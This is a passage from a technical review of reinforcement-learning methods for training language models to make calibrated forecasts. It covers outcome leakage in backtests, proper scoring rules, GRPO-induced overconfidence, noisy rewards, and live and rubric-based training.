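To test finding evidence separately from judging it, the team then saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave each set to several models to read. The readers' Brier scores were only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's. When both models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. So most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and much less from better searching. This fits Levy's plateau if having enough evidence to read matters most. Without any articles, every reader's score was about 0.1 worse.

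AlphaBet also gets more training out of each event by having the model forecast it on several dates, with more news available each time. This turns 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the full version. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

### How outcomes leak

Leakage makes a forecaster look better in tests than it is. It can also make the forecaster worse if it occurs in the training data, as happened with the unfiltered OpenForesight questions, because the model learns to rely on clues that won't exist for real future events.

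Edited web pages are a common source of leaked information. Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with Google set to return only pages from before each question opened. A language model found later information in a third of the 38,879 pages returned. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

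Some of the pages had changed since publication. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were unchanged but had newer material around them. A 2016 article, for example, appeared beside a link to news of a missile test in December 2023. One page was labelled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025, and the absence of a war from it was a clue to the answer.

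El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leakage affects forecasts. On 93 questions from 2025, a model given only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, and the same model given pages with major clues scored 0.108 (lower is better). The team had picked these questions because at least one page gave away the answer, so leakage would improve the score less on an average set. But that improvement is about twice what Turtel and colleagues got from training, so even partial leakage could be mistaken for real progress. *Future-as-Label* relies on publishers' stated dates, which the audit found can be wrong.

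Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page is old. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic, because today's search engine ranks old pages using later information about what became important. Deleting edited pages doesn't fix this, nor does using a fixed archive if the model that searches it was trained on later text. Paleka and colleagues suggest older search models or simple word matching, but these may find less useful evidence.

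A model may also repeat an outcome from its training data as if it were a prediction, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes. Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users that answers may be outdated, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, gave details of a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi when told that its cutoff was later. The details might have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting. The model's release date is a safer limit, because its weights can't contain information about anything that happened after they were fixed.

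The developer's choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. Because she died in 2022, a developer could include the question in a 2025 backtest with the answer no. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that answer, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

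Questions written from the news have a related bias, because newspapers report what happened much more often than what didn't. One question in a dataset is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests a yes. Simple classifiers that detected such patterns answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions correctly.

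News reports can also appear well after the event. For OpenForesight's test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find when each answer first became public, and kept only the 64% of questions that resolved in the test period. They skipped this costly step for the training set. Some training questions may therefore have come with news excerpts that contained the answer, even though the excerpts stopped a month before the supposed resolution date.

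Training can leak information from one event to another. If a model is trained on who won an election and then gets a question about the same party's primaries, the election result gives it information about the answer. Paleka and colleagues point out that sorting events by date prevents this, but that the model has then always been trained on what happened just before each question, so it learns only short-range forecasting. In practice the order may matter little, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training.

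Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model trained on the same events enough times drifts towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. It can earn a high reward by remembering each outcome, without searching or reasoning. Memorising does more harm here than in maths, where the memorised answer is at least true. If an event had a 60% chance of happening and did happen, a model that memorises "100%" has learned the wrong probability. This limits how often a developer can reuse a fixed set of events.

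Developers usually combine several defences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four: a date filter on the search, a language model that checks the results for leaks, data tools that stop at the forecast date, and a block on web pages that announce the outcome. Filtering can also introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues note that an article that was later edited may originally have pointed to the wrong answer. Deleting it removes misleading evidence that forecasters faced at the time, which makes the backtest too easy.

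### Where past events run out

The forecast must start after the model's cutoff and the event must resolve before today, so no forecast can span more than the gap between those dates. Long forecasts are also scarcer than short ones. If the gap is 270 days, a 30-day forecast can start on any of about 240 days, but a 240-day forecast on only about 30. The developer can't add longer questions that happened to resolve early, because that would introduce the selection problem in the Queen Elizabeth example. A short gap also means that all the training events come from one period. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to forecast economic indicators during a boom and then does badly in a recession.

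Using an older model widens the gap between the training cutoff and the present, but older models are generally weaker and have less information about the recent past. Another option is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. A model trained on text up to 2015 could be tested on more than ten years of resolved events, enough for five-year forecasts. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* cites two such projects, from 2024 and 2025, as a partial remedy for leakage. The developer would have to pay to train a new model from scratch without any later text, and someone would still have to show that the skill it learned carries over to a current model.

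Lee and colleagues propose two ways to use events from before the cutoff. The first is to ask about comparisons that the model is unlikely to have memorised, such as which of two products released at the same time sold better. They cite a project that trained a model on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which would perform better. The model reached 77% accuracy on later pairs, while untrained systems did no better than chance. It is not yet known whether this improves forecasting in general. The second is to invent alternative histories. For a rocket launch that succeeded, for example, a language model would write realistic news reports leading up to a failure, so that remembering the real outcome would no longer help. They have not tested this idea, and the invented reports might contain their own clues to the outcome.

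Each new base model also makes old questions useless. OpenForesight ends in April 2025, so a model trained on news up to 2026 may already have learned every answer in it. Because the method for making questions is automatic, a developer can run it again on newer articles. But a newly released model has few events after its cutoff, so the developer must either wait for more or train on a small set. News articles are also getting harder to obtain. Reuters and the Associated Press had already blocked the public archive from copying their articles, and many other established outlets did the same in 2025.

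Updating can't be put off for long. In OpenForecaster's test, both trained and untrained models gradually became less accurate from May to August 2025, even though they could read news published until a month before each question resolved.

The method also works only for events that the model's answer does not influence. However old the case is, an archive can't show what would have happened under a different business plan or treatment. Levy's training questions included personal decisions, such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" Such a question can be resolved only if the person does X, and the answer doesn't show whether they would have regretted the alternative more.

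## Turning a single outcome into a reward

The model gives a probability, but the event either happens or doesn't. The developer can't mark the forecast right or wrong like a maths answer, because even a good forecast can be followed by the less likely outcome. The reward should instead be highest, on average, when the model states the true probability, even though nobody ever learns that probability.

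### Scores that make honesty pay

A *proper scoring rule* scores a probability against an outcome so that forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other answer scores worse on average.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.8. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.2² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, which averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 1.0 costs nothing four times in five and 1 the fifth time, an average of 0.20. In general, for a true chance q and a forecast p,

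average Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating anything other than q.

Some reasonable-looking formulas don't have this property. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, a forecast of 0.8 for an event with an 80% chance of happening would receive an average penalty of 0.32. A forecast of 1.0 would average only 0.20, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

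The other common choice is the *log score*, which gives log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.8 scores −1.6 and a forecast of 0.99 scores −4.6 (in natural logarithms). A forecast of exactly 1 would score negative infinity, so developers cap the loss. Ye and colleagues show that the cap makes the rule slightly improper. If the loss is capped at 6.9, which is the loss when the outcome was given a probability of 0.001, then for an event rarer than that, a forecast of zero scores better on average than the true probability.

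Strictly proper rules all have the same best answer, but training with different ones can produce different models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with five such rules, using the same 7,076 yes/no news questions and the same settings. On 965 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186. Training with either the log score or the Brier score lowered it to 0.165. The worst of the five, a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%, lowered it to 0.173. The rules differed more in calibration error, which fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score, 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.095 with the worst rule. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

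### How GRPO undoes the incentive

GRPO, the method behind most of the forecasters in the last section, turns each rollout's reward into an *advantage*, which sets how much training strengthens or weakens that rollout. For rollout i, with reward r_i, in a group of rollouts on the same question,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

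In maths, the division does little harm because each problem has a fixed right answer, so dividing only changes how much each problem counts in training. In forecasting, the same question can have two outcomes, and the rewards are more spread out under one than under the other. For example, a group might have just two forecasts, 0.8 and 1.0, for the event with a true chance of 0.8, with the negative of the Brier score as the reward.

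| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Reward for forecasting 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Advantage of 1.0, without the division | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 1.0, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

An overconfident forecast usually scores slightly better than a calibrated one but occasionally scores much worse. Under the Brier score, the occasional large losses outweigh the frequent small gains, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards shrinks each loss to the size of a gain. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, in a group of two the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The forecast closer to the outcome therefore wins by the same amount, however small the difference. For any event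 with a chance above 50%, the higher forecast wins more often than not, so training pushes the model towards 100%.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out what happens in larger groups, and Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. For a yes/no question and a large group, dividing has the same effect as replacing the true chance q with

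q̃ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀),

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ is the same figure if it doesn't (leaving out ε). Suppose the model is already honest and its forecasts cluster tightly around 0.8. Near 0.8, a small change in the forecast alters the Brier score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. So σ₀ is four times σ₁, and q̃ = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.94. Training now pulls the model towards 94%. Once the forecasts cluster there, q̃ rises to about 98%, and the drift continues. The log score gives the same figures.

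If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and there is no distortion. A model can therefore start training normally and become overconfident only as its forecasts converge. With more than two possible answers, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one answer to another.

The remedy is to leave out the division and use A_i = r_i − mean(r). Subtracting the mean is harmless because, in a group of G rollouts, it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction.

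### A test on archived gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 made-up yes/no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true rate of yes answers. They trained a minimal model that only picks a probability from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model answered 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category with a true rate above 50%. Without the division, its answers matched the true rates.

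Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of a CRISPR screen, an experiment that alters many genes and records how cells respond. This screen turned down the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in a line of human cells. They grouped the responses into 50 patterns of gene activity. For each question, the model gave the probability that altering a particular gene would have a strong effect on a particular pattern. Its reward was the log score, and the test questions were about genes it hadn't seen in training.

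The table also includes two other RL methods, neither of which divides by the standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward.

| Training method | Calibration error, invented data | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
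| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here means how often the model's forecast was on the right side of 50%. Overconfidence doesn't change that, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The comparison puts standard GRPO at some disadvantage. Its score on validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested a late version to see the effect of continued training. Stopping earlier would have produced a less overconfident model. Bereket and Leskovec also balanced the data so that half the answers were yes, although strong effects are rare in the real screen. The trained model's probabilities would therefore be far too high for a laboratory choosing which genes to test. On balanced data, even a model that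 always answered 50% would be almost perfectly calibrated.

The screen's results had been public since 2022, so Bereket and Leskovec never had to wait for an experiment. They made 16 training passes over the same outcomes. Their result is about noisy outcomes and would apply equally to outcomes that arrived instantly.

The problem also affects much larger models. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, with and without the division for each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score. With either reward, the version trained with the division made forecasts that were too extreme, and it became steadily worse on both scores while its accuracy stayed about the same.

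### Training on 110,000 questions

At about the same time, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to forecast real events, using 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability counted as completely wrong. A second set of experiments added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles and other data.

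The team compared four training methods. The first two were standard GRPO and GRPO without the division. The third, ReMax, subtracts a baseline (an estimate of the expected reward) and also doesn't divide. The fourth, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The three RL methods used each question only once, in date order, because a second pass led the model to memorise the outcomes. Each main run took about three days on eight H100 chips.

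The model trained with standard GRPO was overconfident, as expected. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. The model was asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, reasoned that this was very unlikely, and answered 0.000. On another question, it reasoned that the probability was 1 unless it was missing something, then answered 1.

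Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model began switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence and leaving out parts of words. The Brier score depends only on the final number, so it doesn't penalize gibberish in the text before it. Dropping the division also makes training more sensitive to unusually large errors.

The team responded with guardrails. An automatic scorer deducted reward for stray foreign text, for gibberish and for a missing explanation, and the team also limited the length of responses and set a rule for stopping training early. With the guardrails and the larger dataset, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges and gibberish became less common, though some broken sentences remained. (A share of extreme forecasts isn't wrong in itself, since some events really are nearly certain.)

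The test set had 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The two trained models in the table used the larger dataset.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
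| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax ensemble beat o1, a leading reasoning model of the time and probably 10 to 100 times as large, by a margin that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. A single ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. The ensemble's improvement to 0.190 came from both more training questions and combining seven forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 100,000 generated questions helped. The market still led the ensemble by 0.039, more than the 0.025 the ensemble had gained over the untrained model. The traders had an advantage because they could read anything, while the model saw only headlines.

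The team also simulated betting on each test question. They bought one "yes" share if the model's forecast was above the market price or one "no" share if it was below, and paid an extra cent for fees. The ensemble's bets would have cost $433 and made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if its forecasts reflect some information that the market price doesn't. Nearly all the ensemble's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where traders were least sure.

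The trades were only simulated, though, on the assumption that somebody would have sold at the last quoted price. Even the untrained model made a profit, which suggests that the simulated market may have been easier to beat than a real one. The team warns against reading the result as an estimate of real trading returns.

Later projects, including those by Chandak and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, also dropped the division. The method is now simple enough that Thinking Machines has published it as a tutorial, *Forecasting with RL*. The tutorial trains models on 1,024 resolved market questions, with 32 forecasts per question and one minus the Brier score as the reward. On 256 later questions, Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.171 and GLM-5.3's from 0.205 to 0.153 (converted from the rewards reported in the tutorial). Two passes over the questions caused no obvious overfitting,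 but most of the improvement came in the first.

### When one outcome is too noisy

Even a correct reward can favour the worse forecast on a single question. In the table with two forecasts, training without the division still favours the overconfident 1.0 four times out of five. The 1.0 forecast's advantage averages −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so by the sample-size formula used earlier, it takes about 60 such questions before the average is clearly below zero. Distinguishing 0.8 from 0.9 takes about 250 questions, and extra rollouts on the same question don't reduce either number.

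Levy tested how much this matters with an artificial problem, using school maths questions with answers between 25 and 75 and treating each answer as a percentage chance. If the answer was 40, the software drew a random outcome with a 40% chance of yes and scored the model against that outcome instead of against 40. For comparison, Levy trained one model on the correct answers and another with a reward only for proper formatting, which teaches no maths. In one run, the model trained on random outcomes came closer to the one trained on correct answers. In a second run with different random draws, it came closer to the one rewarded for formatting. Whether the model learned therefore depended largely on the luck of the draws. Levy's formula for GRPO includes the division, which may have contributed to this.

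This result is one reason Levy chose to train on market prices. A price summarises many people's estimates of the probability, so it is a much less noisy target than a single yes-or-no outcome. But the model also learns the market's mistakes, and gets no reward for being right when the market is wrong.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found another substitute. At each play of an American football game, their model estimates the probability that the team with the ball will win. Rewarding it with the Brier score against the game's result made its calibration worse. They give two reasons. A single game's result is a very noisy sign of the probability halfway through, and training on the final number also turned the model's written reasoning into incoherent arguments, much like the gibberish in the Polymarket experiments.

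They fixed the noise by having the reward compare the forecast with an *empirical win rate* instead of the single outcome. This is the share of past games that teams in a similar situation went on to win. If such teams won 80% of the time, a forecast of 0.8 scores better than 1.0 on every question, so there is no need to average over 60. To keep training from damaging the reasoning, they either had the model answer without reasoning or excluded the reasoning from the training update, so that training changed only how the model states the final number. When it answered without reasoning, a model with 7 billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading model with no special training.

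A simple table of past results had the same Brier score as the trained model, and so did the untrained leading model. The trained model had in effect learned the table, and that alone is of little use when the table already exists. The market was slightly more accurate than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the others didn't have. The method also needs many similar past cases. Football has thousands of games under nearly the same rules, but there is no comparable record for predicting whether a parliament will confirm a particular prime minister.

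Single outcomes failed as a reward in football but worked in the Polymarket experiments. One likely reason is that a football game has well over a hundred plays but only one result. If the model forecasts the winner at every play, one lucky win affects the reward for all those forecasts. So 10,000 plays may contain fewer than 100 independent outcomes, while 10,000 separate market questions contain many more.

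Outside forecasting, *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that averages usually train models better than single results. It trained models to identify an animal by asking questions. One version got a reward for how much its question would reveal on average, over all the possible animals and answers, and solved 43.3% of the games. The other got a reward for how much the actual answer revealed, and solved 34.0%. The first version also did better at identifying plants and countries, but worse at identifying celebrities, where it solved 17.3% of the games and the second solved 23.3%.

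*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice of reward source as a tradeoff between variance and bias. An actual outcome is noisy but right on average. A market price or a win rate is less noisy, but if it is wrong, it is wrong in the same direction every time.

### Answers that aren't yes or no

Open-ended questions need a different reward. When the model is asked who will be Ukraine's next prime minister, it gives a name and the probability that the name is right. If the reward were only the Brier score of that probability, the model could name an implausible candidate, state 0% and get a perfect score.

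Models rewarded only for the accuracy of their stated confidence can learn to avoid answering. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards for models that answer questions and state their confidence. When the reward was only the log or Brier score, the models left more than 80% of the questions unanswered and accuracy fell below 1%. Rewards that also gave credit for correct answers kept accuracy between about 63% and 72%.

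Paying only for correct answers fails in the opposite way. A wrong guess then costs no more than an admission of ignorance, so, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* explains, the model learns to guess, and its calibration often gets worse. The paper's solution is to add the two parts together:

reward = c − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated probability of being correct. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model honestly states q, the average reward works out as q². A candidate with a 60% chance therefore earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing. It pays to name the likeliest candidate and also to be honest about the odds. OpenForecaster's reward, designed by Chandak and colleagues, was of this type.

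### Which noise more data removes

Chance in the outcomes averages out over independent questions, but much more slowly over related ones. Suppose a developer has 500 questions about companies' results in the same quarter, and each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.05 because all the companies depend on the same economy. These questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, by the usual formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.05), where n is the number of questions. Even a million would be equivalent to no more than 20. The developer needs questions from other quarters, which can take years to accumulate.

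The model's own answers vary too. It may forecast 60% on one attempt and 75% on the next. Combining several forecasts of the same question reduces this variation without any new outcomes, but it can't remove an error that all the forecasts share, and it did little for the untrained model in the *Future-as-Label* experiments. How training affects the variation may depend on the scoring rule. When Turtel and colleagues compared five rules, the model trained with the log score had the least random variation, while the one trained with the Brier score made the best use of relevant information.

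More data doesn't correct errors in the reward itself. With GRPO's division, for example, a larger dataset only gives the model more time to drift towards 0% and 100%. More data doesn't fix mistakes in recording outcomes either. Suppose the software that looks up results gets 5% of them wrong at random. Events with a true chance of 98% will then appear to happen 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2% of the time. The Brier score will reward the model most for forecasting 93.2%, and training on more questions will move its forecasts closer to that wrong number.

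## Live training and the forecasting skill gained

When developers train a model on past events, outcomes leak easily to the model, and usable questions run out at its cutoff. Live training avoids both problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. No search engine can return the answer, and new questions are available every day. But the developer has to wait for every outcome. In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues keep that wait to about a day.

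### One day in FutureWorld

Each cycle has five steps:

1. *Writing questions.* Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes/no questions with templates. A language model removes any that nobody could check, that don't matter or that would be unsafe to publish. About 2,047 a day remain.
2. *Choosing 500.* The system gives each domain a similar quota, groups questions that resemble each other and keeps one from each group. This reduces the number of related outcomes.
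3. *Forecasting, at 20:00.* The model makes four rollouts per question. In each, it must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The system stores the searches, the results and the forecast.
4. *Marking, at 20:30 the next day.* A separate program for each source looks up what happened. The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the model gave no valid probability.
5. *Updating.* GRPO updates the model, skipping the text that came back from the search engine, because the model didn't write it.

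On this timetable, each new batch of questions goes out half an hour before the outcomes of the previous batch arrive. The model therefore makes its forecasts before it has learned from the previous day's outcomes, so its rollouts are slightly stale. This lag is much shorter than the 128 updates that He and colleagues' method handled.

Han and colleagues trained three open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days on two A100 chips and saved a copy of each model every day. They then tested all nine copies of each, including the untrained one, on the same 500 questions on the same day. Some days are easier to forecast than others, so scores from different days would not have been comparable. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved from one copy to the next, calibration error fell gradually, and most domains improved.

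The training used very little information. FutureWorld could retrieve about 64% of outcomes on schedule, or 322 a day. If that held for all eight days, each model learned from about 2,570 outcomes, which carry at most 2,570 bits. At that rate, collecting as many outcomes as OpenForesight has questions would take more than five months.

Some of the improvement may reflect simple habits, such as answering "probably not". A high of 84–85°F in Dallas is one of many possible results, so questions like that usually resolve no, and a small model that starts near 50% can improve quickly just by learning to say 10%. But Han and colleagues also tested the models for five days on a separate benchmark of up to 50 questions a day, which included multiple-choice questions and numbers to predict. Answering "probably not" wouldn't help with predicting numbers. All three models did better on this benchmark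 after training, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

FutureWorld doesn't block Polymarket, Metaculus or similar forecasting sites, so a model might also become more accurate by learning to find and copy the current odds. Han and colleagues list this as an open problem. Copying wouldn't help with questions that nobody else has forecast.

### Which questions drop out

FutureWorld tries to retrieve each outcome once and discards the question if it fails. This removes 36% of questions, and it favors events whose results appear on time, such as share prices, temperatures and match results, over court rulings and official statistics, which are often late. An earlier filter keeps only events predicted to resolve the next day. The model therefore trains mostly on events that resolve quickly and have results published on time.

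Discarding postponed events can also teach the model wrong probabilities. Suppose the system asks 100 questions about whether a parliament will pass a bill the next day. Thirty votes are postponed, and 56 of the other 70 bills pass. The correct forecast was 56%, because a postponed bill doesn't pass that day. If the source lists no result for the postponed votes and the system drops those questions, 56 of the remaining 70 resolve yes, and the reward favours a forecast of 80%, which ignores the risk of delay.

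Questions that haven't resolved after one day could be checked again later. FutureWorld's benchmark checks outcomes after two days instead of one so that more questions have resolved. In training, the current model could answer a question again from the stored search results once a late outcome arrived. Han and colleagues haven't built this, but they list longer delays as future work.

### Marking the reasoning instead of waiting

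Echo, a system from the company UniPat AI, also asks a model about future events, but it avoids waiting for the outcomes. A language model marks each forecast by its reasoning, using a scoring guide called a *rubric*. Machine Heart's *Echo* gives examples of the criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. One is whether the forecaster identified specific warning signs and outside triggers, and another is whether it worked out how several causes combine.

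Echo still uses outcomes, but only to choose the rubric. UniPat runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how well their forecasts turned out, using Elo ratings like those in chess. For each domain, language models propose rubrics, and an automated search refines them to bring the ranking they produce as close as possible to the leaderboard's. Rubrics chosen using a fixed set of outcomes can then be used to mark any number of new forecasts.

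The quality of the reward therefore depends on the search. The leaderboard covers only 12 models. The rank correlation between two random orderings of 12 items has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a search through hundreds of rubrics would find some that match the leaderboard well by luck. The search also picks rubrics that distinguish between different models, whereas RL needs rubrics that distinguish between several attempts by one model. A rubric that rewards thoroughness might rank the 12 models correctly but be useless for comparing one model's attempts.

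The published results don't establish how much forecasting skill live training adds. In March 2026 Echo's model, EchoZ-1.0, led the leaderboard with 1034.2 points to 1032.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons. EchoZ-1.0 also had a better Brier score than Polymarket's traders on 57.9% of questions where the traders' confidence was between 55% and 70%, but a forecaster can achieve that without any skill. If the market's probability is 60% and is correct, a forecast of 65% scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, but has a worse Brier score on average.

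*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for rubrics. Its forecaster works in segments. In each one, it follows a single line of inquiry, then writes down the evidence, its current probabilities and the questions still open. The software then clears the raw search results from the forecaster's working text. Another model, GLM-5.2, scores each segment from 0 to 1 on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. Serious faults, such as invented facts, get −1. Scoring each segment separately helps with credit assignment.

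The team started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They first trained it on examples of this way of working, then used RL with the rubric as the reward and without any outcomes. The table gives Brier scores on two sets of live questions.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained model, working in segments | Not tested | 0.193 |
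| After training on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric RL with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric RL with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| Human reference | Not given | 0.134 |

With the spread assumed in the earlier sample-size example, chance could produce a gap of about 0.013 on 229 questions and 0.017 on 126. On ForecastBench, PPO improved on the previous stage by 0.041, well above both figures. On the Polymarket questions, the RL stage added only 0.015, and most of the gain came from working in segments and from the examples.

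Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. They checked 150 forecasts on 30 Polymarket questions by hand and found that forecasts with reasoning errors were right about the outcome about as often as those without. Thirty questions are too few to tell whether this is true in general, but if it is, correcting the errors wouldn't make forecasts more accurate.

They also prove that rubric rewards make the training updates less noisy without changing them on average. The proof assumes that the rubric is calibrated, meaning that each segment's score matches the final reward the forecaster can expect from that point. Only outcomes can show whether a rubric is calibrated, so a developer who uses one still needs some outcomes, though far fewer than without it.

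### What 10,000 outcomes added

Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic tested what outcome training adds to a forecasting system that already works well. The results appeared in March 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. In Mantic's system, research agents first collect news and write a briefing. A second model reads the briefing and predicts when the event might next happen, using a weighted mix of scenarios, each with its own probability distribution over dates. Software then calculates the total probability that the event happens before the deadline.

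The team trained only the second model, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, each with a briefing prepared in advance. They used the Brier score as the reward and, like Turtel and colleagues, left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score.

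The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. It used a log score adjusted so that always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above those of Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models the team tested. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to about 69%.

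The briefings and tools mattered at least as much as the training. Without them, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them.

The trained model also made different mistakes from the other models, which makes it useful in a combination. The best average of five forecasts that the team found used two from the trained model, a weight of 40%, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. However, when the team removed each model in turn and chose the best mix again, the score fell further without Grok 4 than without the trained model. The team chose the weights that did best on the test questions, so the best weights might differ on new ones.

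Some of the gain may come from hindsight. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so many concern events that happened after the test questions resolved. Training on these later events could reveal how the earlier ones turned out, a leak that Paleka and colleagues warned about. The leading models in the comparison had no such advantage, because their training cutoffs came before the tournament began.

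Even taken at face value, the experiment shows that outcome training can bring a weaker open model level with the best general models, but not that the best general models would gain as much from it. OpenForecaster and Levy's model are also open models that matched or outperformed larger ones after training.

### Progress without outcome training

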